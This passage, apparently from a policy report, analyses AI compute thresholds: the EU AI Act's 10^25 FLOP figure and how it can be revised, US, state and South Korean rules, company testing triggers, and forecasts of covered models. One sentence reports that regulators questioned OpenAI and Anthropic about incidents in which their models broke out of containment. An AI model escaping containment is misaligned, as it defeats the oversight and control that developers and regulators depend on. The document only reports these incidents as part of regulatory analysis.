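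The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel. The panel can issue an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk or meets the conditions for systemic risk (European Commission, *Article 90*). The panel has 60 independent experts, and its work includes classifying models, according to era.gv.at's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026).

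### Who can change the 10^25 figure

Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds when this is necessary for them "to reflect the state of the art" (European Commission, *Article 51*). A delegated act lets the Commission change details of a law without a new vote on the whole law. The article mentions developments that could require a change, such as algorithmic improvements and increased hardware efficiency. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators.

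Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reads this as a statutory duty to update the thresholds when necessary. The European Commission uses weaker language. Its guidelines describe a power to adjust them, and its Q&A, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), says it "may update the threshold". The law firm's reading fits the word "shall" better, but the duty has little force because the Commission decides when a change is necessary. The Act sets no review date or formula for the number and doesn't specify whether it should rise or fall.

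The two examples in Article 51(3), better algorithms and cheaper hardware, may not call for the same change to the threshold, because only better algorithms reduce the compute that an ability requires. The Commission says in its questions and answers that the aim is to keep singling out the most advanced models. The preamble, on the Commission's *Recital 111* page, adds that thresholds should strongly predict a model's generality, capabilities and risks, and a threshold could meet one of these tests without meeting the other.

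The procedure is fairly quick. Under Article 97, the Commission consults experts from the member states and adopts the delegated act, after which the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have three months to object. Either can extend this to six months. If the compute needed for an ability falls tenfold a year, which is Anson Ho's best guess, it falls by a factor of 1.8 in three months and 3.2 in six. The required compute can fall much further before the procedure begins. Between August 2024, when the AI Act entered into force, and the end of November 2026, it would have fallen about 13-fold at 3× a year and more than 200-fold at 10×.

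In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a study for the Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) proposed filling this gap with regular review periods and continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups. Their advice doesn't bind the Commission.

Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that by April 2026 experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. He expected tens of models to pass 10^25 FLOP within months. MLex's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, which gives no year, reported that the Commission would brief governments in September on plans for an update.

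No change seems to have followed by late November 2026. The Commission's online text of Article 51 still gives 10^25. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, is known mainly for postponing the rules on high-risk systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) also lists new prohibitions and stronger enforcement tools among the law's main changes, but not a new compute threshold.

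There is also no sign of revised guidelines. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026, probably by mistake, since the guidelines themselves are dated 18 July 2025.

The AI Act's scientific panel contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models broke out of containment, according to the European Commission's notice of 25 November 2026, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The notice mentions no qualified alert or designation, but it isn't a full record of the panel's work.

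### The lower threshold for general-purpose models

The guidelines contain a second number, 10^23 FLOP, which helps developers work out whether they have a general-purpose model. A model meets the criterion if its training took more than this amount of compute and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Providers of general-purpose models have lighter duties, mainly to document the model, follow copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

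This number has little to do with what a model can do per unit of compute. The preamble of the Act suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general-purpose. The Commission therefore estimated the training compute of eight models of roughly that size and got figures from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The smallest of them, with 600 million parameters, trained on 36 trillion tokens:

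6 × 6 × 10^8 × 3.6 × 10^13 ≈ 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP

If developers train small models on even more text, the typical compute used to train a billion-parameter model will rise. By the Commission's reasoning, the indicator might then rise too, even as better methods make each operation more useful.

The Commission has already raised the number once, from 10^22 FLOP in the draft, as the law firm Freshfields notes, to 10^23 in the final version. The Commission explains that its earlier examples below 10^23 FLOP came from academic groups and research non-profits, which it decided were not representative of the models the law should cover. The change took less than three months, from the opening of the consultation on 22 April 2025 to the final text dated 18 July. This was possible because the guidelines don't bind providers, and the Commission can amend or withdraw them without a delegated act. It has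 promised to review them as soon as practical experience or changes in technology, society or the market make this necessary.

The criterion is only indicative, and the guidelines give examples where it leads to the wrong answer. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech meets the criterion because it generates text and exceeds the compute threshold, but it is not general-purpose because it does one narrow task. A model that plays chess or forecasts the weather doesn't meet the criterion, however much compute is used to train it. A protein model that produces only amino-acid sequences would presumably fall outside for the same reasons. The EU thus limits its general-purpose rules by what a model can do and produce, but sets no separate compute threshold for any field of science.

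### Modified models

A company that fine-tunes someone else's model does not usually take on a provider's duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it takes them on only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Even then, its duties for an ordinary general-purpose model cover only the modification, so it has to document what it changed and what new data it used.

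DeepSeek-V3 took roughly 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so modifying it would trigger the rule at about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Often the modifier can't find out how much compute the original model used. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes the fallback, which is a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for other general-purpose models.

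This rule works poorly for recent methods. The reasoning training behind o1, for example, produced a large gain for probably less than 20% extra compute. A downstream company that achieved something similar with an open-weight model would stay well below the one-third threshold. The rule does spare thousands of small firms that make minor changes, as intended. But it measures a modification by its compute, and compute has lately been a worse guide to gains in ability in post-training than at any other stage.

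### What counts towards the total

Two developers could train equally capable models and report different compute totals, depending on which operations they count. For its lower threshold, the Commission tells developers to count only the compute that directly updates the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, the general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

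| Activity | Does it count towards 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the teacher model used in distillation | No |
| Training reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning | No |
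| Experiments that only teach the researchers something | No |
| Evaluations and safety testing | No |

Counting the compute used to generate discarded samples can push a model over the threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model with 50 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP. One trillion of those tokens are the best tenth of the 10 trillion that a 400-billion-parameter model generated. At two operations per parameter per token, generating all of that text took 2 × 4 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the threshold. Without the discarded text, it would be 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

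If that synthetic text were publicly accessible, the developer could leave out the compute used to generate it and report 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission allows this because such data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. That is a fair reason, but it means the same model can be above or below the threshold depending on whether someone published its training text.

Leaving out the teacher's training run suits a threshold aimed at how abilities spread, but it also lets a distilled model stay below 10^25 FLOP however much compute its teacher took. Experiments are also excluded, so the compute a company uses to find a better training recipe isn't counted.

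All these figures come from the providers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter whose signatories argue that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations and that the EU should be able to check claims about compute. Without such checks, a more exact threshold would help little, given the 30% margin and the judgement involved in counting.

### The two federal rules that the United States dropped

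President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations to the federal government, along with their security measures and safety test results. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was 10^23. The order counted integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so companies could not avoid the threshold by doing much of the arithmetic with whole numbers.

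Crossing a threshold in the order led to notification and further scrutiny, not a ban, as Heim and Koessler recommend. The Secretary of Commerce was to define the technical conditions and update them regularly, as needed. The order's numbers applied only until the Secretary had defined those conditions. The Secretary could therefore change either or both thresholds without action by Congress.

The biological threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one, but far above the compute needed to train the smallest useful models. At full speed, a single A100 would need about ten years to perform 10^23 operations. The 67-million-parameter protein model trained on one chip in a day and matched a much larger model at predicting the effects of mutations. Although the order singled out a dangerous field, it set no separate timetable for updating that field's threshold and no rule linking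 the threshold to measured progress. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before anyone could see how updates to either threshold would work.

The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, an export rule from the last days of the Biden administration, would have required licences to export the parameters of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. It exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one. As open-weight models improved, more closed models would have become exempt without any official changing the 10^26 threshold.

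The exemption made sense for export control, because a licence achieves little when foreign buyers can download a better model. Progress by open-weight developers could narrow the rule's scope, but better algorithms could not extend it to models trained with less than 10^26 operations. The Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal in May 2025, two days before companies were due to comply.

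### State laws with compute and revenue tests

California and New York have since put the 10^26 figure into state law, along with a revenue test for developers, and Illinois' SB 315 takes the same approach. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total counts the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Every developer of such a model has some duties, but only those whose revenue, including affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year have the heaviest ones, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

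A company's revenue matters only if it exceeds the compute threshold. A very rich developer that reaches a dangerous ability with 5 × 10^25 operations has no duties under the law. The revenue test spares small companies the heaviest duties if they train above the compute threshold, but it does not address models below the threshold becoming more capable.

SB 53 has the clearest timetable of these laws. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers covered. It must consider new technology, scientific literature, and national and international standards. It must also consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can verify that they are covered, both of which favour a compute figure over a capability test.

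California has no quick way to act on the department's annual review, because the department can only recommend changes to the threshold and the legislature has to pass a new law to make them. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency reset the compute threshold by regulation from 2027. The EU has a fairly quick procedure for changing its threshold but no fixed schedule for reviewing it.

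New York's RAISE Act first used a different test. In the version the legislature passed in June 2025, a frontier model had to exceed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. The bill also covered models distilled from a frontier model if their own compute cost more than $5 million. That clause would have covered some of the small, capable models that a plain compute threshold misses, but only if the authorities could show which model they had been distilled from.

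The amended act uses California's combination of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. This removed a weakness of the cost test, whose $100 million threshold covers fewer training runs every year as computing gets cheaper. New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers and report every year. Changing the number in the statute is up to the legislature.

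### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of very large systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the systems' lives. The act leaves the threshold for cumulative training compute to a presidential decree, which the government can change without amending the act.

South Korea's decree sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. To be covered, a system must also meet science ministry criteria that take account of the state of the technology and the level of risk. These criteria can exempt a large but unremarkable model, but they can't bring in a capable one that used less compute, so South Korea has no equivalent of the EU's power to designate models below the threshold.

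### Company policies based on effective compute

AI companies came closer than any legislature to adopting a trigger that accounts for algorithmic progress. Several promised to repeat their tests for dangerous abilities whenever effective compute had grown by a set factor. A more efficient model could therefore trigger new tests even if its training used no more compute.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 required new tests whenever effective compute doubled. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from the same year, required them after a fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 aimed for tests after a sixfold increase. If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold, and tests come due about every three, six and eight months, respectively. If training compute stopped growing but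 efficiency kept improving at the same rate, the fourfold trigger would still require tests about every fifteen months.

Effective compute accounts for pre-training better than post-training, so two of the companies made separate provision for post-training. Google DeepMind also planned to test after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic added a trigger for six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements. Under the same policy, Anthropic would measure the fourfold increase with automated tests in fields relevant to the risks, so a model that had improved mainly at creative writing, for example, would not necessarily reach that threshold.

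The companies later moved away from these multiples. OpenAI's revised framework of April 2025 ties testing to each frontier model release and to other significant changes in what the company deploys. Google DeepMind replaced its sixfold target with a commitment to test its most powerful models regularly, and Anthropic rebuilt its policy in February 2026 around periodic risk reports. Testing every important release is simpler and doesn't depend on an uncertain estimate of efficiency. But outsiders can check less, because the company decides which models and changes are important enough to test.

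A company can compare a new model with its own previous one by running both on the same tests. A law covers developers with different models, data and methods, so a legislature that wanted to use the multiples would have needed a common reference model and an agreed way to measure gains against it.

| Rule | Number | What is counted | Who may change it | On what grounds | How often | Differs by domain? |
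|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | All compute that adds to capabilities, with exceptions | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Technological developments, such as better algorithms or hardware | When necessary | No |
| EU, general-purpose indicator | 10^23 FLOP | Compute that updates parameters | Commission | Practical experience, technology, society, market | As soon as necessary | Only models that generate language, images or video |
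| EU, modified models | One third of the original's compute | Compute used for the modification | Commission | Same as the row above | As soon as necessary | No |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26 operations | Training compute | Secretary of Commerce | Left to the Secretary | Regularly, as needed | Yes, 10^23 for biological sequence data |
| US export rule (withdrawn) | 10^26 operations, with an exemption tied to open-weight models | Training compute | Commerce Department | Exemption grew as open-weight models improved | Exemption moved continuously | No |
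| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations, and $500 million in revenue for the heaviest duties | Original run and later modifications | Legislature, advised by the Department of Technology | Technology, science, standards | Advice every year from 2027 | No |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Training compute | Legislature | Left to the legislature | Oversight office reports every year | No |
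| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP, plus further criteria | Cumulative training compute | Government, by decree | Left to the government | No interval in the act | No |
| Former company triggers | Growth of 2×, 4× or 6× | Effective compute | The company | The company's own judgement | At any time | Anthropic measured growth in risk-relevant fields |

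## Whether a threshold should fall, stay or rise

The AI Act lets the Commission change its threshold but doesn't specify a direction. Heim and Koessler describe the choice between lowering and raising a threshold as a dilemma. If the threshold falls as fast as methods improve, it keeps marking the same level of ability, but it covers more and more developers, including start-ups and universities, and the regulator has to oversee them all. If it rises, the regulator can stay focused on the few most capable models, but older dangerous abilities spread among models below the threshold.

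Better algorithms cause only part of this growing burden. They bring in small developers mainly when the regulator lowers the threshold to keep up, while cheaper chips and larger budgets bring more developers above a fixed threshold. If hardware price-performance improves 1.3× a year, the regulator would have to raise the threshold 1.3× a year to keep the dollar cost of the cheapest covered run steady. But to keep the threshold at the same level of capability while algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, the regulator would have to cut it by two-thirds every year.

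A threshold can also rise because regulators learn more. Heim and Koessler point out that governments cover large models because those models might be dangerous, though no one is sure that they are. If testing shows that models of a certain size pose little risk, governments no longer have that reason to cover them.

In 2024 Heim and Koessler put the frontier at 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, so the EU's threshold of 10^25 covered models at the frontier, while the US order's 10^26 covered only models beyond it. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 3, which was released in February 2025. The EU's threshold is now well below the frontier. Heim and Koessler considered a threshold at that level very cautious and the most likely to cover harmless models. Like the Commission, they read the Act's phrase "most advanced" models as a standard that changes over time. On that reading,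 the Commission should raise its threshold as long as leading developers keep using more compute.

### Why efficiency sets an upper limit on lowering

Heim and Koessler treat the efficiency rate as the fastest pace at which a threshold may need to fall. A threshold that falls at this rate stays tied to one level of ability, but regulators want to control risk, and the same ability can become less dangerous over time. For example, defenders may use AI to find and fix software flaws before attackers do, or authorities may get better at handling emergencies.

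A simple formula captures the argument. Let a be the factor by which methods improve each year. Let d be the factor by which better defences raise the compute needed to train a model that can still do the harm, if methods stay the same. After t years, the threshold that matches a fixed level of risk is

T(t) = T₀ × (d / a)^t

Suppose a is 3. If defences don't improve, d is 1 and the threshold has to fall threefold a year. If attackers need a model worth twice as much compute each year, d is 2 and the threshold has to fall only 1.5-fold a year. If d is also 3, the threshold can stay where it is, and if d is 5, it can rise by two-thirds a year.

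The efficiency rate is an upper limit only if d is at least 1. Heim and Koessler allow that AI may help attackers more than defenders, and that malicious users may become more numerous or more willing to use it. Then a weaker model is enough to cause the same expected harm, and the threshold would have to fall faster than methods improve. Nobody has measured d for any danger, so the limit rests on a reasonable assumption about how societies adapt, which may not hold for a particular threat.

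### Who reaches an ability first

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why both halves of the dilemma persist. As chips and algorithms improve, developers get more ability per dollar, which has two effects. The access effect is that more developers can afford to train a model with a given ability. The performance effect is that every developer, including those already ahead, gets a better model for the same money.

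Suppose three developers can spend 10^26, 10^25 and 10^24 FLOP on a training run, and a particular ability now takes 10^26 FLOP to reach. If better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year and budgets stay the same, the second developer reaches the ability in about two years and the third in about four. By then the first developer can train a model that would have taken 10^28 FLOP at the start. The largest developer therefore stays ahead and tends to reach new abilities, including dangerous ones, first. Pilz and colleagues give the example of GPT-4, probably the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, which showed new abilities in mathematics and coding.

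In their model, budgets stay constant, everyone has the same methods, and developers can use only the models they train themselves. In practice, the largest developers have increased their spending faster than others and keep some discoveries secret, which widens their lead. Publishing a model's parameters narrows that lead, because it gives everyone the model's abilities at once. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by only several months, so a model with these assumptions is better at predicting who will encounter a danger first than how long others will take to encounter it.

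The rule that new dangers first appear in the largest runs also has exceptions. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth or less of GPT-3's total. Similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon. GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5 but was more capable. Its new abilities came from a large developer, as Pilz and colleagues would expect, but not from that developer's largest run.

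### A fixed danger, a new danger and a moving balance

The case for lowering a threshold is strongest when the danger comes from a fixed ability. A model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen can still do so after better models appear. Pilz and colleagues describe a related situation, which they call a performance ceiling. Programs could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so further progress made little practical difference and smaller developers could catch up. Similarly, once a small developer's model gives instructions good enough to cause the harm, it is about as worrying as a large developer's.

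Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could set the threshold about ten times lower than current models require, as a buffer against later improvements in post-training. Reasoning training alone would have used up that buffer, since it was worth roughly a tenfold increase in pre-training compute.

Lowering the threshold stops helping once someone publishes an open-weight model with the ability it was meant to contain. People who want to misuse that ability can then use the published model instead of training their own, and a training threshold offers no way to recall copies already downloaded. Later models with the same ability add little risk, unless they are easier to misuse or to run. A regulator who wants to contain a fixed ability therefore has to act before the first such release, because lowering the threshold years later mostly adds paperwork.

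If the main danger is in abilities nobody has seen before, the performance effect is a reason for a threshold that rises with the largest runs. Only a few companies can produce such abilities, and a regulator has limited staff to study them. Setting the threshold this way means accepting that older abilities will spread, which is defensible if society can use the time between discovery and spread to prepare. Pilz and colleagues want governments to require leading developers to share what they learn during that period.

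The third possibility is that danger depends on the balance between attack and defence. Large developers could use their better models to detect intrusions by weaker ones, and they can run many more copies even when their models are no longer much better. In that case, d in the formula could be well above 1 for cyber attacks. Defence may be harder in biology. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable protein predictor may not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a somewhat weaker one. Checks on DNA orders and laboratory equipment could still help, because they make the physical steps harder whatever the model can do.

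These cases call for different changes to the same threshold, so algorithmic progress alone is not a reason to raise or lower it. A regulator who cites algorithmic progress to justify an update also has to state which danger the threshold is meant to address.

### How many models a threshold covers

A fixed threshold covers more models every year. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, project the total compute that developers will spend on training and divide it among models of different sizes according to past patterns. Their median forecast is that by the end of 2028, 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP (90% interval: 103 to 306) and 81 will exceed 10^26 FLOP (45 to 148). The number of new models above each threshold also grows every year. Kumar and Manning warn that this could strain regulators and burden a growing number of developers.

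Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reaches similar numbers with a different method. It projects the largest training run of each year from spending, chip prices and the length of the run, then estimates how many other notable models will come out and how close their training compute will be to the largest. Notable models are those that set records, attract many citations or are otherwise important. In the median scenario, 235 of them exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2030. The figure is 61 if investment levels off after the clusters now under construction, and 528 if investors pay for a trillion-dollar cluster.

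| Threshold | Known models, mid-2025 | Kumar and Manning, end of 2028 | Epoch AI, start of 2027 | Epoch AI, start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 33, and 22 more that are possible | 165 (103–306) | – | – |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 (45–148) | about 30 (10–80) | 235 (61–528) |

A smooth curve between Epoch AI's two dates gives roughly 120 models above 10^26 at the end of 2028, which is inside Kumar and Manning's interval. This agreement is limited evidence that the forecasts are right, because both extrapolate the same growth in training compute. In Epoch AI's median scenario, the compute used for the largest training run grows 4.6× a year. If developers keep finding ways to improve models with less training compute, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, both forecasts could be too high.

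The count of known models comes from a list that Epoch AI compiled from recent releases, leaderboards and download figures. Its newest entries date from mid-2025, so the true number is now higher. The two models above 10^26 are Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and the estimate for Opus 4 is speculative. Three of the 33 models generate video, and the rest are mostly language models. Epoch AI also searched for audio, biology and game-playing models but found none above 10^25, so a general threshold at that level has had no visible effect in those fields.

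Outsiders can't count these models precisely, so regulators need compute figures from the developers. Epoch AI rates only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision. For some models whose developers publish little, it infers compute from benchmark scores, a method that misses by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models with known compute. For example, it puts Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, although the model took 7.9 × 10^24 and belongs below the EU's threshold. The uncertainty is greater for GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI lists at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, while the estimate from its size relative to Kimi K2 was 3–6 × 10^26. The two estimates fall on opposite sides of the American threshold.

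A lower threshold would cover many more models. When Epoch AI made its forecast in May 2025, at least 324 models had probably exceeded 10^23 FLOP, about ten times as many as were known above 10^25. If the EU's threshold fell by a factor of three each year, it would drop from 10^25 to 10^23 FLOP in a little over four years, and developers would release many more models in that range in the meantime.

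### Fixed, indexed and relative thresholds

A regulator can set a fixed threshold and revise it by decision, or write a rule that changes it automatically. An indexed threshold could fall with measured efficiency or rise with the amount of compute a dollar buys. A relative threshold could be set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date. Heim and Koessler want regulators to be able to override any automatic rule, since an index won't reflect new evidence about risk.

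The table compares these rules over three years. The assumptions are that the threshold starts at 10^25 FLOP and the largest run at 10^26, that efficiency improves 3× a year, that the largest run grows 5× a year, and that a dollar buys 1.3× more compute each year. The third column refers to an ability that needed exactly 10^25 FLOP at the start.

| Rule | Threshold after three years | Position of the original ability | Models covered |
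|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 10^25 FLOP | 27 times below the threshold | More every year |
| Indexed to efficiency | 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP | At the threshold | Many more, including small developers |
| Indexed to dollar cost | 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP | About 59 times below | More, but no cheaper runs |
| Relative, one-tenth of the largest run | 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP | About 3,400 times below | A fairly steady number |

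An efficiency index suits a danger that comes from a fixed ability, but it requires agreement on a rate, and any error in that rate compounds each year. Suppose the ability initially takes 10^25 FLOP and the law assumes efficiency improves 3× a year. If the true rate is 10×, the ability needs only 10^22 FLOP after three years, and the threshold is 37 times too high. If the true rate is 1.6×, the threshold is nearly seven times too low, and hundreds of developers may have duties for no good reason.

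Indexing a threshold to dollar cost has the narrower aim of keeping small developers below it as hardware gets cheaper. California's vetoed SB 1047 took this approach by covering training runs that both exceeded 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million.

A relative threshold keeps regulators' workload predictable. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028 will use at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run to date. Epoch AI expects 11 such models in 2030, but its range runs from 3 to 56, so whether the number stays steady depends on how many companies can afford to keep training models near the largest scale.

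One company can also move a relative threshold for everyone. Before Grok 3, the largest training run with an estimate on Epoch AI's list was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A threshold set at one-tenth of the largest run would have been 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and Grok 3's release would have raised it ninefold to 4.6 × 10^25. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which matched Grok 3's general benchmark score about a week later, would have fallen below the new threshold at an estimated 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, though that estimate is rough, with a range from 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26. Whatever the exact figure, a developer that uses compute inefficiently could free a more efficient rival from its duties. Using the third-largest run, or an average across several developers, would make the rule less sensitive to one company.

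*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) proposes setting the threshold at a percentile of the models released in a year. Such a threshold adjusts automatically, but its level depends on which models count. If the law covers the top 5% of a thousand models, it covers 50. If hobbyists release another thousand tiny models, it covers 100, and the threshold falls although nothing has changed at the frontier. Developers would also have to wait until the end of the year to learn whether the law covered their models, unless the regulator used the previous year's distribution.

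### Compute as a failing proxy

Hooker would apply her percentile to an index of several measures, because her main objection is to using compute as the measure of risk. She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes too fast for anyone to choose a threshold well. No government has explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26, and researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Some known harms, such as toxic text and leaks of memorised private data, already increase with size in models far below either threshold.

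Her evidence that small models now beat large ones is less direct. She cites Falcon 180B, an open-weight model that Meta's Llama 3 8B easily outperforms, and a leaderboard on which more and more models with over 13 billion parameters score below the best smaller one. Both comparisons use parameter counts, which leave out how much text each model was trained on. Falcon 180B has about 22 times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B, but Meta trained its model on roughly four times as much text, so by the usual formula Falcon used only about five times as much training compute. Efficiency did improve between the two, but by less than the parameter counts suggest.

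Dean Ball, a policy writer who later worked on AI in the White House, argues that thresholds fail whether or not governments raise them. In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he points out that developers pay for compute and so try to use less of it even without regulation. His 2024 Hyperdimensional piece *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* argues that governments have to raise a threshold as compute gets cheaper or it will burden start-ups, but when they raise it, the abilities they were worried about appear in small models. He gives the example of models with 8 billion parameters that matched the original GPT-4 on key benchmarks within 18 months. He accepts that a threshold is a reasonable short-term way to identify the models that the four largest AI companies will train over the next couple of years.

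Other critics focus on what happens after training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model below the threshold could match one above it if its users run it with enough compute. It also explains why counting that compute toward the threshold would be awkward, since the same model would be above or below the threshold depending on how someone used it. The effect has a limit, because a model as weak as GPT-4 might not be able to make good use of 100,000 times more compute.

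Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges what thresholds are for. They see compute only as a first filter for identifying models that deserve a closer look, with evaluations then determining what the developer has to do. They argue that evaluations can't replace this filter because testing comes too late and may miss a dangerous ability. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that a threshold is the best available tool for limiting the burden of regulation, because it exempts nearly everyone.

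This reply deals well with harmless models above the threshold, because an evaluation can release them from further duties. It deals less well with dangerous models below the threshold, which are never evaluated and which algorithmic progress makes more common. The reply is therefore most convincing for a fairly low threshold that triggers only a notification, and least convincing for a high one that triggers every duty at once.

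Some critics would replace the model-based test. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado wants Congress to have CAISI, the government's testing centre, develop and regularly update a definition based on dangerous capabilities. That would avoid applying different rules to two equally capable models, but a developer might not know before training whether its model will qualify. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) would regulate large AI developers instead of particular models. Their proposal fits the finding that large developers usually encounter new dangers first, and it would cover GPT-5 however much compute OpenAI used. It would not cover a small developer that reproduces an old ability, so it leaves the access effect to other laws.

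### When small clusters are enough

Lowering a threshold works only while someone can detect the training runs it covers. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines this limit for a regime much stricter than any current law. Governments would prohibit training above a set amount of compute, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, restrict research that makes training more efficient, and verify that other countries do the same.

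Once improved efficiency lets a small, unmonitored cluster train a dangerous model, a lower training threshold is no longer sufficient by itself. Authorities could respond by monitoring smaller clusters, which is more expensive and intrusive. Barnett thinks compute-based control would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train such a model.

A rough calculation gives an idea of the timing. Assume that an ability takes 10^26 FLOP today and that each H100 chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second for three months:

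| Cluster | Compute in three months | Time until it is enough at 3× a year | At 10× a year | At 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.1 years | 6 months | 3 months |
| 100 H100s | 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 5.3 years | 2.5 years | 1.4 years |
| One H100 | 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP | 9.4 years | 4.5 years | 2.5 years |

Better chips would shorten these times, and new methods would lengthen them if they help large runs more than small ones. The last row is also extrapolated far beyond anything researchers have measured. The middle row is more worrying for a regulator than the last, because many companies and universities could obtain a hundred chips. Developers may also learn to train one model across several small clusters. Ball points out that anyone who wanted to avoid a rule requiring data centres to identify large customers could then learn from the rule itself how finely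 to divide the work.

Barnett concentrates on training because it is much easier to control than the use of trained models. A leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and nobody has a reliable way to prove that every copy of a model has been deleted. He counts a model as dangerous if it can help develop a more dangerous successor, so the limit would have to be low enough to prevent the training of models that speed up AI research. He considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, and expects that governments would have to restrict some research to hold back AI for more than a few months.

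He doesn't give a date after which control becomes impossible. Nobody knows before training what abilities a model will have, or how many untracked chips would be too many, so governments may learn that they have lost control only after it happens. He therefore recommends acting early by tracking existing chips, building location checks into new ones, and keeping chip production concentrated in a few places.

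Barnett acknowledges that these measures matter less for laws that rely on liability or on companies' reports, as the EU's and California's largely do. Lawmakers can still lower the thresholds in such laws, and law-abiding developers would comply. But a threshold of 10^23 FLOP would include training runs that a hundred H100s can finish in about a month. Without a way to detect those runs, the duties would fall mainly on developers willing to report themselves.

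## One update schedule or several

A regulator who decides to update a compute threshold has to choose how often. If the compute needed for training falls faster for some capabilities than for others, the regulator also has to decide whether one schedule can cover them all.

### How long a number can stand

Suppose a threshold starts exactly at the compute that some ability requires. If methods improve by a factor of a each year, the threshold is a^t times too high after t years. Let k be the largest error the regulator will tolerate. The threshold needs changing when a^t reaches k, which happens after

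t = ln k / ln a

years. The intervals below are arithmetic from assumed rates, not published estimates.

| Tolerated error (k) | 1.6× a year | 3× a year | 10× a year | 20× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 18 months | 8 months | 4 months | 3 months |
| 3× | 28 months | 12 months | 6 months | 4 months |
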